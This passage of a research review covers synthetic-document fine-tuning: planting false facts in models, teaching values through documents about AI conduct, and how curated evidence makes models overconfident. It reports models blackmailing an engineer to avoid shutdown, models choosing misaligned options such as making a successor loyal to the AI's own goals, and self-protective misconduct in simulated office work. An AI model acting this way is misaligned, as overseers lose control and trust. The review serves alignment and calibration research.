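Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, also trained on planted facts, caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Catching a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may have picked up some quirk of synthetic text.

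These impressive results measure how often a model sides with the false fact, not how confident it is that the fact is true. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true version or the false one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 45 assert a claim, 5 deny it and 50 call the evidence mixed. If the judge treats the last group as ambiguous, the belief rate is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent, even though half of the original answers were uncertain. Discarding ambiguous answers hardly matters for cake temperatures, but for a contested empirical claim they might be the best answers.

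### What makes the documents work

A document's realism, which a careful human reader would look for, affects a model's beliefs surprisingly little. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the invented world, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude fix one kind of fault at a time. Removing contradictions and asserting the claim more directly each strengthened the belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

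In another comparison, the researchers changed the people and institutions named in finished documents. Famous names, invented names and no names produced about the same degree of belief, though a historian would trust some of these sources more than others. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

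Models trained on varied documents about a fact applied it much more often in indirect tasks than models trained on paraphrases of a single description, though both did about equally well on direct questions. Someone who asked only direct questions could therefore mistake a shallow belief for a deep one. Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but they needed more if the claim was blatantly false.

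Training also installs a false fact more easily when the model already finds it plausible. For each fact, the researchers measured how probable the original model found the false answer to multiple-choice questions, which explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The claim that violence has declined would presumably be easy to install, since many respectable writers already defend it. But all 24 of the planted facts were false, so the experiments can't establish what happens when a model is trained on a claim that deserves a credence of 0.7.

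### Beliefs set through the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of beliefs. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts, with a few hundred documents for each, and put each fact in front of its documents during training. They tested the model on facts it had never trained on.

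The *belief rate* is the share of answers that act on a fact from the prompt without mentioning that it came from there. On simple questions, this rose from 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, which the researchers counted as a failure, so its low score doesn't show that it rejected the facts. Part of what the training removed was this attribution, which most users would want to keep. The trained model presented the fact as its own knowledge, invented supporting details, and in one case dismissed the truth as outdated.

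These beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the belief more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on facts without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

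They also tested whether planting a falsehood damages a model's other knowledge. They gave models the names of real things and of fictional or invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river, and read off the probability that each model gave to the word "real". They then calculated

reality separation = average probability for 24 real things − average probability for 24 fictional things.

A score of 1 means the model separates the two groups perfectly, and 0 means it can't tell them apart. Models trained on documents about one false fact became much worse at separating the groups, while the new method preserved most of the ability. All the models scored about the same as the original on three standard benchmarks of general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics. A model can therefore get worse at distinguishing what is real without any visible change in its benchmark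 scores.

### Teaching values by describing how AI systems behave

Researchers trained models on existing documents that carry values before they began to write such documents themselves. *ProgressGym* (2024) trained models on historical texts from nine centuries to study how moral views change over time. Newer projects mostly use synthetic documents, which cover the conduct of AI systems, animal welfare or invented worlds rather than disputed history.

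In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to behave the way their training text says AI systems behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Their synthetic documents presented as fact what an AI system chose to do in a high-stakes situation and why it avoided the alternative. These documents made up only about 1 percent of the training text.

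The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two options. One dilemma asked whether an AI system designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives how often models chose the misaligned option, the one that went against what developers would want:

| Text about AI in the training data | Dilemmas that the documents covered | Dilemmas that they did not cover |
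|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most, because the first might only measure how well the models had learned their training examples. Only the good examples carried over to new dilemmas. However, when the researchers added the bad examples only at the end of training, the misalignment rate on new dilemmas rose to 60 percent or more. Part of the benefit of the good examples survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

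Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of stories, and both worked far less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. The first kind was public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The second was a set of about 29,000 new stories about a virtuous entity. One explanation is that most of the words in fiction go to plot and scenery. Another is that the documents about dilemmas closely resembled the test questions, in which case the gap in results reflects that similarity more than a weakness of fiction.

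Anthropic had better results with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AI characters who live up to it. They then tested whether the models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The stories narrated the characters' thinking, so they showed reasons as well as conduct. Anthropic's models are also probably much more capable than the small ones that Tice and colleagues trained. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might work.

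Evidence that reasons matter comes from training on example conversations. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its values in these examples, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Conversations in which the assistant instead advised a user with an ethical dilemma worked equally well with a small fraction of the text.

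Documents were better than conversations at teaching what the constitution contains. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained on chats full of unfamiliar information might learn the information but also learn that the assistant makes things up. They tested whether the model recalled or invented facts about the constitution, but not whether its wider factual beliefs stayed accurate.

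### Values that arrive as factual claims

The closest parallel to defending a value with a disputed fact comes from *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026). Its documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions practise because it makes them more efficient and innovative. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately left out moral instructions, such as telling the model to care about animals. The template for the documents also included the claim that AI systems trained to be helpful and harmless "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities", with supporting findings credited to institutions picked at random from a list of 50.

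Whether kinder treatment of animals makes an organisation more efficient is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by industry. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that compassion and efficiency must eventually conflict, but argue that real organisations are often so far from the best possible arrangement that they can improve both. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify documents in which the two always go together. Such documents also make compassion depend on a factual premise. A model that has learned to be kind because kindness improves efficiency might have less reason to be kind when it doesn't.

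A model trained on about 2,500 such documents scored 77 percent on the researchers' test of compassionate reasoning, while one trained on a similar number of compassionate questions and answers scored 40 percent. The comparison is uneven, because the documents provided 5.12 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million. The effect also extended beyond animals, as models trained on the documents showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density. This suggests that the documents taught something broader than facts about farming.

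The advantage faded quickly with ordinary training:

| Further ordinary training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Nobody knows whether the models' belief in the invented research findings also faded, because the test measures compassion. It includes some marks for citing scientific evidence and avoiding unwarranted certainty, and the model trained on documents did better on the second of these. But the judge, another language model, assesses whether an answer sounds suitably humble, and an answer can sound humble while relying on a false claim. Scores did not change significantly on the researchers' other tests, which covered power-seeking, accepting correction, resistance to misuse and commonsense reasoning.

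Brazilek and Tidmarsh also say that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that credible names made no difference. Slocum and colleagues had better evidence on this point, since they changed the names and left the rest of the documents nearly intact. The disagreement could also reflect the difference between learning a fact and learning a value.

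### Keeping the value apart from the facts

A developer can express a value in training documents without making claims about the world. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the text of ordinary pretraining documents unchanged but inserted moral comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of them. They wrote each comment in the first person as the assistant, to evaluate the preceding text against a written constitution. They describe the documents as teaching the model about the world and the comments as teaching it what the assistant values.

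In principle, adding a comment to a document is a much better way to teach a value connected with a contested empirical claim. A table of medieval homicide rates could keep its original figures and caveats, followed by a comment that every one of those deaths was a loss. The comment would hold whether the rates rose or fell. Minder and colleagues didn't test this, and a careless author could still slip a factual claim into a comment.

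Their largest models had 3 billion parameters. Those trained on comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution more closely than those trained on the same comments only at the end. The models trained on comments throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models favored learning and creativity. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points as the researchers increased model size and the amount of training text. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from documents added late. The two projects used different texts and tests, so the best time to teach values is still unresolved.

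The wording of the comments mattered. In smaller experiments, third-person comments and plain summaries taught the constitution barely better than no comments at all. Much of the benefit on the moral dilemmas also disappeared when post-training didn't use a matching style. Minder and colleagues found general capabilities largely intact, with a small drop in the larger models that received comments late. They suggest that the drop could be chance, or that the new persona took up capacity that would otherwise have stored facts.

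### How later training overrides a value

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues found that documents about desired behaviour could lead two models to draw different values from identical fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how robust such effects are. They invented a world, which the model couldn't have seen before, where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The documents stated rules and described people and systems applying them.

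After that, every model was trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. Because the examples fit both fairness and low cost as motives, only the documents could teach the model which was right. When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents chose the fair crew 90 percent of the time.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the fair one. The model now chose the fair crew only 13 percent of the time, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens of documents that included the charter. The reverse experiment had a similar but weaker result. A model trained on documents about saving money went from choosing the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time to 46 percent.

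In ordinary conversation, the model that had stopped following the charter was almost indistinguishable from the one that followed it. Its knowledge of the rules was just as good, and it endorsed them about as often. If a developer teaches a value through factual claims, later training might therefore weaken the value and leave the belief in place. The developer could end up with a model that is overconfident about the decline of violence and no more committed to the institutions that the claim was meant to support. Baines and colleagues didn't test claims about the real world, so their results don't show that this happens, but the risk should be investigated.

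Documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses during fine-tuning. Compliance with the two that appeared only in documents rose from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. It rose less when the researchers removed worked examples from the documents and left only descriptions.

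The study is limited because most of it concerns one artificial task and most conditions had a single training run. The researchers also used public methods, and they expect AI companies to have better ones. Kutasov and colleagues found, by contrast, that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But that training supported what the documents taught, whereas Baines and colleagues added examples that opposed their documents. According to Baines and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI also found that such effects tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason. Documents therefore seem to help when later training supports them and to be unreliable when it doesn't.

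### Whether anyone checked the facts afterwards

Most of these projects checked that their training hadn't made the model generally worse. The table sets out what the documents contained and how the researchers tested knowledge or ability afterwards:

| Project | What the documents contained | Tests of knowledge or ability |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | False facts with supporting detail | Belief in the planted facts and their implications |
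| Sutradhar and Roger | False facts matched to a prompt | Three capability benchmarks; telling real things from fictional ones |
| Tice and colleagues | Supposed conduct of AI systems, with reasons | Seven capability benchmarks, two of them on factual recall |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Values, reasons and stories | Recall of the constitution |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Claims that compassion brings good results | A commonsense reasoning benchmark |
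| Minder and colleagues | Moral comments on ordinary documents | Standard capability benchmarks |
| Baines and colleagues | Invented rules, with examples | Knowledge of the rules |

Tice and colleagues describe scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, as largely consistent, but the score fell from 0.53 to 0.47 in the two versions that received the good examples late. Each version was trained only once, so nobody can tell whether the documents caused the drop. Scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, stayed at about 0.1 throughout, which left little room for them to fall.

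These accuracy scores also don't measure calibration, because they ignore how confident the model was. Sutradhar and Roger's test comes closest to measuring confidence, because it uses the model's probabilities. But it only covers whether things exist, which has a clear answer, and it measures how far apart the two groups are, not whether the probabilities match how often the model is right. None of the tests in the table would show that a model had become too confident in a claim on which experts disagree.

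## Why one-sided evidence makes a model overconfident

A developer could train a model only on accurate statements about the decline of violence and still make it overconfident by leaving out accurate statements that count against it. *Curated evidence* is true or plausible material that someone selected because it supports a chosen conclusion.

### Eight studies, with three left out

Suppose researchers have carried out eight independent studies of a claim. Five favour it with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, and the other three oppose it by 3 to 1. For a reader who starts with a credence of 0.5, each favourable study multiplies the odds by 3, and each opposing study divides them by 3:

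all eight studies: 3⁵ / 3³ = 9, so odds of 9 to 1 and a credence of 0.90

the five favourable studies: 3⁵ = 243, so odds of 243 to 1 and a credence of 0.996

The five studies are real and the arithmetic is correct. The mistake is to treat them as though they were all the evidence.

If the odds of 9 to 1 are right, nine in ten claims with this record are true. The expected penalties under the logarithmic score are then

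credence of 0.90: −0.9 log(0.9) − 0.1 log(0.1) = 0.33

credence of 0.996: −0.9 log(243/244) − 0.1 log(1/244) = 0.55

Almost all of the second penalty comes from the one claim in ten that is false. The Brier penalty rises only from 0.090 to 0.099, so a developer who relied on that score might overlook the problem.

A curator can distort a reader's credence more when the literature is larger. If ten studies favoured the claim and eight opposed it, the full record would still support odds of 9 to 1. The ten favourable studies alone would give odds of 59,049 to 1, and a reader who accepted those odds would have an expected penalty of 1.10, which is worse than the 0.69 for someone who has read nothing and says 0.5. Selection can also reverse a conclusion. If only three of eight studies favour a claim, the full record supports a credence of 0.10, but a reader who sees just those three will arrive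 at 0.96.

Real studies vary in quality, and many aren't independent. Pinker, Clauset and Fagan's team all used the Correlates of War data, for example. Five papers about the same wars might provide only as much evidence as one or two independent studies, so a reader who multiplied their likelihood ratios together would be overconfident even if nobody had picked the papers to favor one side.

### When a reader can correct for the selection

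A reader who knows how someone chose which evidence to report can often correct for the bias, because that choice is itself part of the evidence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. He tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three tosses, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

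The same goes for the studies. Suppose each study favours the claim with a probability of 3/4 if the claim is true and 1/4 if it is false, which produces the likelihood ratios above. What a reader should conclude from five favourable studies depends on where they came from:

| Where the five favourable studies came from | Correct credence |
|---|---|
| Someone picked five studies before knowing their results | 0.996 |
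| They are the five best of eight, and the other three may have gone either way | 0.97 |
| They are the only favourable ones out of eight | 0.90 |
| They are the five best of 20 | 0.63 |
| They are the five best of 100 | 0.50 |

A curator with 100 studies to choose from could almost certainly find five that favour a claim even if it were false, so finding five is almost no evidence that the claim is true.

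Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows that a suspicious enough reader can even force full disclosure. In its example, a salesman may hide some of the data about his product but can't lie about it. The buyer can tell when something is missing and assumes the worst about it, so a salesman with good data will disclose it. Silence then looks worse, so salesmen with middling data disclose theirs too, until only those with the worst data have any reason to keep quiet. In another version, the buyer has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This version is close to the second row of the table.

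Milgrom says he makes an extreme assumption, that the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." The buyer also has to be suspicious, and people often aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 422 people played a simple game for 45 rounds. One player saw a secret number and either revealed it or stayed silent, and the other guessed the number. Guessers earned more when their guess was accurate, and the other players earned more when it was high.

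In theory, guessers should have assumed the lowest possible number whenever the other player stayed silent. They guessed too high, and they slowly improved only if they learned the hidden number after every round. Statistics about how often players revealed each number didn't help. Even the guessers who improved held naive beliefs about what the other players were doing. They seem to have learned to guess lower after losing money when the other player stayed silent, without working out why they should.

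A reader who doesn't know that anyone selected the evidence is in a worse position. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's strategy of promoting independent research that happened to suit it. In the simulations, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them every real result that favours the familiar one. In many simulations, all the scientists became more than 99 percent sure that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it wasn't, even though nobody had faked or suppressed any results.

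The propagandist depends on studies that point the wrong way by chance, as small studies often do. If a treatment works 55 percent of the time and each study tries it ten times, about 26 percent of studies will have fewer than five successes. With 1,000 tries per study, fewer than one in a thousand will have fewer than 500. Policy makers do better when they hear from more of the scientists. But if they can listen to only a fixed number, adding scientists to the field often hurts them, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to pass on.

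Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers, who apply Bayes' rule to every result, as rational. They aren't fully rational by Yudkowsky's standard, because they never ask why a result reached them. But Weatherall and colleagues point out that some apparently reasonable rules for discounting suspect sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

### Which kind of reader a language model resembles

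People often understand training as approximate Bayesian updating. The network starts with many possible methods of predicting text, and each batch of documents shifts weight towards the methods that predict best. An ideal Bayesian reader would correct for how the evidence was selected on its own. If it met thousands of polished documents that all cited the same five studies, it would consider that somebody might have produced them to persuade it.

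However, the model can predict the documents well without working this out, just by learning that they cite those five studies. Its score on them will be much the same whether it concludes that the claim is nearly certain or that the writers were selective. Unlike the better feedback in Jin's experiment, the curated documents also don't reveal what was left out.

A model has an advantage over the simulated policy makers because it has probably seen the omitted studies already, in pretraining text that includes Pinker's critics as well as his admirers. If it recognised that the curated documents contained nothing new, it would have no reason to change its credence. But if it counted the five favourable studies a second time, its odds would rise from 9:1 to 2,187:1, and its credence from 0.90 to 0.9995. The simulations by Weatherall and colleagues allowed this kind of double counting. When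 they removed it, the propagandist became less effective but the results were otherwise similar.

Models can learn to rely on some sources more than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on definitions that linked random aliases to famous people, and on questions and answers about the aliases. One meaningless string of letters marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that contradicted them. They then trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two markers, but no questions. The model absorbed the definitions with the reliable marker more than the others.

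This is encouraging, but the effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, though it grew with size and today's leading models are far larger. In one test, definitions with a marker the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable marker, which the researchers couldn't explain. Most importantly, the model had learned which marker to trust from questions with known answers, and the question of whether violence has declined doesn't have one. A model might learn from checkable questions that textbooks are more reliable than campaign leaflets, but it could then trust synthetic documents too much, since developers often write them in the style of textbooks and news reports.

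The evidence from synthetic documents also suggests that models don't correct for selection very well. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts, it made little difference whether the documents cited famous or invented sources. Earlier work by Kang and Choi, which they cite, suggests that models settle conflicts in their training data by how often each claim appears. Slocum and colleagues also put the same tag in front of every synthetic document, and the models still came to believe the contents. But the tag didn't mark the contents as unreliable, so this isn't a fair test of warning labels. So current models probably resemble the policy makers more than Milgrom's suspicious buyer.

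### Overconfidence, convenient facts and brittle values

The most direct harm is overconfidence in the selected claim. Slocum and colleagues demonstrated part of the mechanism experimentally by training models to assert false facts and defend them in argument. When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model declined to answer about 50 percent of the time, while the trained model declined only 20 percent of the time. The trained model had some reason to answer more often because it had acquired information on the subject, but that information was false.

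These documents asserted falsehoods outright, whereas a curated collection might consist of accurate reports of real studies. It is still reasonable to infer that such a collection would raise a model's confidence from a justified 0.90 to something like 0.996, because the training method is the same and it is easier to make a model believe disputed claims than blatant falsehoods. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and confidence might rise less in a model that remembered the opposing studies.

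The model may also pick up a general habit of asserting facts that suit good values. For example, a model trained on documents that often praise courts for reducing violence might generalize to any admirable institution, and claim good effects for institutions the documents never mentioned.

In recent related experiments, narrow training changed models' broader preferences, and the direction of the change depended on how earlier training had explained the narrow behavior. Li and colleagues trained two models on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One model had previously trained on documents that explained these preferences by a commitment to affordable goods, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport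 and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions about economics and culture.

This experiment showed values spreading, though, not a habit of shading the facts. The nearest evidence about facts is Sutradhar and Roger's finding that models trained on a single falsehood became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. This could be an early stage of such a habit, or just general confusion about what exists. The effects of narrow training also don't always spread. Kutasov and colleagues trained models to behave well in scenarios much like the ones in their tests, and the models improved on those tests but not on separate, broader checks of their behaviour. So a habit of shading the facts is plausible, but it's a weaker inference than overconfidence in the selected claim.

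The third danger appears when somebody challenges the claim. Suppose a user cites a new study that opposes it by 3 to 1. A model that had weighed all eight earlier studies would drop from 0.90 to 0.75. A model that had counted only the five favourable ones would drop from 0.996 to 0.988, a change too small for the user to notice. The model would seem to be resisting evidence, even though it had updated correctly from a bad starting point. If it later took in the three studies it had missed, its credence would also fall to 0.75.

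A worse outcome is that the model stops valuing the rule of law, because its training data always paired the rule of law with falling homicide rates and gave the model no other reason to value it. The model might instead keep the value by rejecting good evidence, as people in Liu and Ditto's experiments seemed to do.

Experiments directly support only the factual half of this danger. Planted beliefs usually survive argument, though blatantly false ones sometimes collapse under scrutiny. But the planted facts in those experiments didn't support any value, so the results can't establish whether a model would lose a value when it stopped believing the supporting fact, or keep believing the fact because of the value. Baines and colleagues found that a few contrary examples could stop a model from acting on a value while leaving its knowledge of the rules intact. That suggests values and beliefs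 can change separately, which would make both outcomes somewhat less likely.

### The case for curation

Defenders of curation can point out that all training data are selected. Developers remove spam, duplicates and abuse, and they favour well-written text. Teachers also have to choose, since no course can cover all the evidence on a subject. Weatherall and colleagues concede that conscientious teachers and writers of literature reviews can hardly avoid using their own beliefs to decide what to include, and so may act as propagandists without meaning to.

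Some kinds of selection are much more harmful than others. If a curator picked four of the eight studies by drawing lots, a reader would be less well informed but still calibrated on average. The bias arises when a study's chance of inclusion depends on what it found. Filtering out spam mostly doesn't select documents by their conclusions, but asking a model to write documents about how liberal institutions made the world safer clearly does.

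A better defence is that reasons teach values more effectively than bare rules, and reasons often include facts. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a set of rules for AI systems. The first stated five rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules about as long as the explanations. Both additions made models behave better, but the explanations did more to prevent models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. One model did this 20 percent of the time with the bare rules, 12 percent with the subrules and 2 percent with the explanations.

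This is good evidence for explaining values to models, but it doesn't show that the explanations need one-sided history. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used documents that explained why an AI system shouldn't protect itself at others' expense. The reasons included that fear of termination can distort judgement and that ends-justify-means reasoning can fail when a model knows too little. The documents also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Together with ordinary fine-tuning, they reduced misconduct in simulated office work from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Some of these reasons are partly factual, but none depends on a disputed trend.

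Human education also simplifies, and this rarely does lasting harm. A child may learn that the world has become less violent years before she hears about heavy-tailed distributions, but she normally goes on learning from teachers, newspapers and friends who disagree. A model usually sees curated documents late in its training, and may then talk to millions of people without reading anything further on the subject. The best defence of simplifying for models is that they get a broad education first, during pretraining, and that the curated documents are a small supplement. These documents might be too few to matter, but Tice and colleagues substantially changed their models' behaviour with documents that made up only about 1 percent of the training text, so developers shouldn't assume that a small supplement is harmless.

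A model with weak values may well be more dangerous than one that is too sure about medieval homicide. But that would justify curating the evidence only if the developer couldn't teach those values equally well by other means.

### Other ways to teach the value

The simplest alternative is to ground the value in reasons that hold however the facts turn out. Documents can explain that courts give the weak a hearing and that punishment without trial is unjust, without mentioning the homicide rate. This leaves the model's credence that homicide declined where pretraining put it, and a later change in the evidence gives the model no reason to abandon the value. The moral comments that Minder and colleagues attached to ordinary documents could be written this way.

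The main drawback of making a value depend less on disputed claims is that this can leave out consequences that matter. If courts save lives, that is a reason to preserve them, and a model that never considers it will give an incomplete and slightly evasive account of why people value courts. Arguments about fairness can also depend on facts, such as whether courts treat the poor fairly in practice. So a developer can reduce a value's dependence on disputed claims but can't always remove it.

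If the documents do discuss the evidence, they should include the best opposing studies. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on a similar idea, since the prosecution and the defence together have a motive to present everything relevant. He thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but adds that many real questions have more than two sides. The violence question is one of them, since homicide may have fallen while war has not.

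Including opposing studies doesn't mean giving each side equal space. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who always reported one result for each theory, as American broadcasting rules once encouraged. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had shared everything, and never faster than if the journalist had picked two results at random. This is *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. In the eight-study example, it can be more costly than curation:

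| What the reader sees | Credence | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All eight studies | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Five favourable studies, labelled as the best five of eight | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Five favourable studies, unlabelled | 0.996 | 0.55 |
| Three studies from each side | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Which of the two mistakes is worse varies from case to case. With the larger literature of ten studies against eight, the unlabelled selection is worse, with a penalty of 1.10 compared with 0.69 for false balance.

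Even the right proportion of studies might not produce the right credence. If a model judges claims mainly by how often text asserts them, five documents in favour and three against would lead to a credence of about 0.63, when the evidence supports 0.90. It would be better to discuss all eight studies in each document and state how strongly they support the claim together. That takes more work, and someone has to judge the strength of the evidence, but critics can dispute that judgement because it is stated openly, rather than left implicit in the choice of documents as it is in a one-sided collection.

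A developer could also keep the one-sided documents and label them as advocacy. The table shows why the label's wording matters. "These are the best five of eight studies" gives a reader nearly everything she needs, while from "this is an advocate's case" she learns only that something may be missing. The model would also have to learn what the label means. Work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that the developer could teach this by first training the model on labelled advocacy about questions with known answers, in which the advocates are often wrong.

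However, labels could teach a model to discount everything in a document marked as advocacy, including the value that the developer wanted to teach. Yudkowsky warns people against a similar error, dismissing any unwelcome argument just because someone selected it. Selected evidence is still evidence, and a reader who already knows the best arguments for her own side has little excuse for ignoring the other side's.

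Of these options, reasons that hold either way and full evidence seem the most promising when used together.

### An experiment to compare them

The decline of violence itself is a poor test case because it has no answer key. Researchers could instead invent a world, as Baines and colleagues did, and decide for themselves what is true in it. The experiment might run as follows:

1. *Create the claims.* The researchers invent 200 claims about the good effects of an institution, such as that towns with open courts have fewer feuds. Each claim has five favourable studies and three opposing ones, and the researchers make 180 of the claims true. They add another 200 claims with three favourable studies and five opposing ones, of which 20 are true, so that a model can't score well just by agreeing.
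2. *Give every model the same background.* Copies of one model train on a neutral archive that reports all the studies once. This stands in for pretraining, in which a real model meets both sides.
3. *Teach the value in different ways.* Each copy then trains on the same amount of text in support of open courts. One set of documents cites only the favourable studies. Another cites the same studies with a label that the model has learned to understand. A third weighs all eight studies, and a fourth gives only reasons that hold either way. A fifth copy reads the favourable studies with no mention of the value, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the value.
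4. *Measure calibration.* The researchers ask for a probability for each claim and compare it with the answer key. Of the first 200 claims, 20 are false. A model that gives every one of them 0.996 is in effect predicting fewer than one.
5. *Look for a habit.* The researchers present new claims with all eight studies in the prompt. Half of the claims would please a supporter of open courts and half would not, but the evidence is equally strong. A model without the habit should give both halves the same probabilities.
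6. *Challenge the claims.* The researchers reveal new opposing studies and compare the change in credence with Bayes' rule. They then test whether the model still defends open courts when doing so is costly.

If the model trained only on favourable studies was as well calibrated as the one trained on all eight, the worry about curation would be largely mistaken. If it was overconfident, and the model trained on all eight held the value just as firmly, developers would have little reason to curate. The choice would be hardest if training on all eight improved calibration but weakened the value. Developers would then have to choose between using labels and giving reasons that don't depend on the studies, and the final test would help them decide.

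The researchers should repeat each version several times, since most of Baines and colleagues' results came from single runs. They should also test again after further ordinary training, which can erase a value quickly, and vary how many documents report each study. If the model's confidence keeps rising as more documents report the same five studies, it is treating repetition as evidence, and a developer could reduce the harm by writing fewer documents.

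## Measuring calibration on questions without an agreed answer

Researchers can check a model's calibration on invented claims because they wrote the answers themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the standard measures need a confidence score for every question and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. A model can give a probability that war has become less likely, but researchers have no agreed answer to score it against.

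Disagreement among annotators makes calibration harder to measure even on much smaller questions. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) covers 2,100 scoring decisions from an educational assessment and treats the majority vote of trained annotators as the correct answer. Claude Haiku's calibration error was 0.051 where the annotators were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Some of that increase may come from treating the majority vote as correct. Suppose a model always picks the majority's answer on the split decisions and gives it a probability of two-thirds, matching the split. It would be right every time when scored against the majority vote, so it would look underconfident by a third.

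Marking can also go wrong when the facts are clear. The first automatic marker in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) was 68.8 percent accurate, partly because it didn't recognise "not a real syndrome" as a denial. A better version agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 80 answers.

### What is known where answers exist

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were correct, and average the gaps:

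calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |share correct − average confidence|

If half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 percent of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and 60 percent are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, every model became more accurate and worse calibrated:

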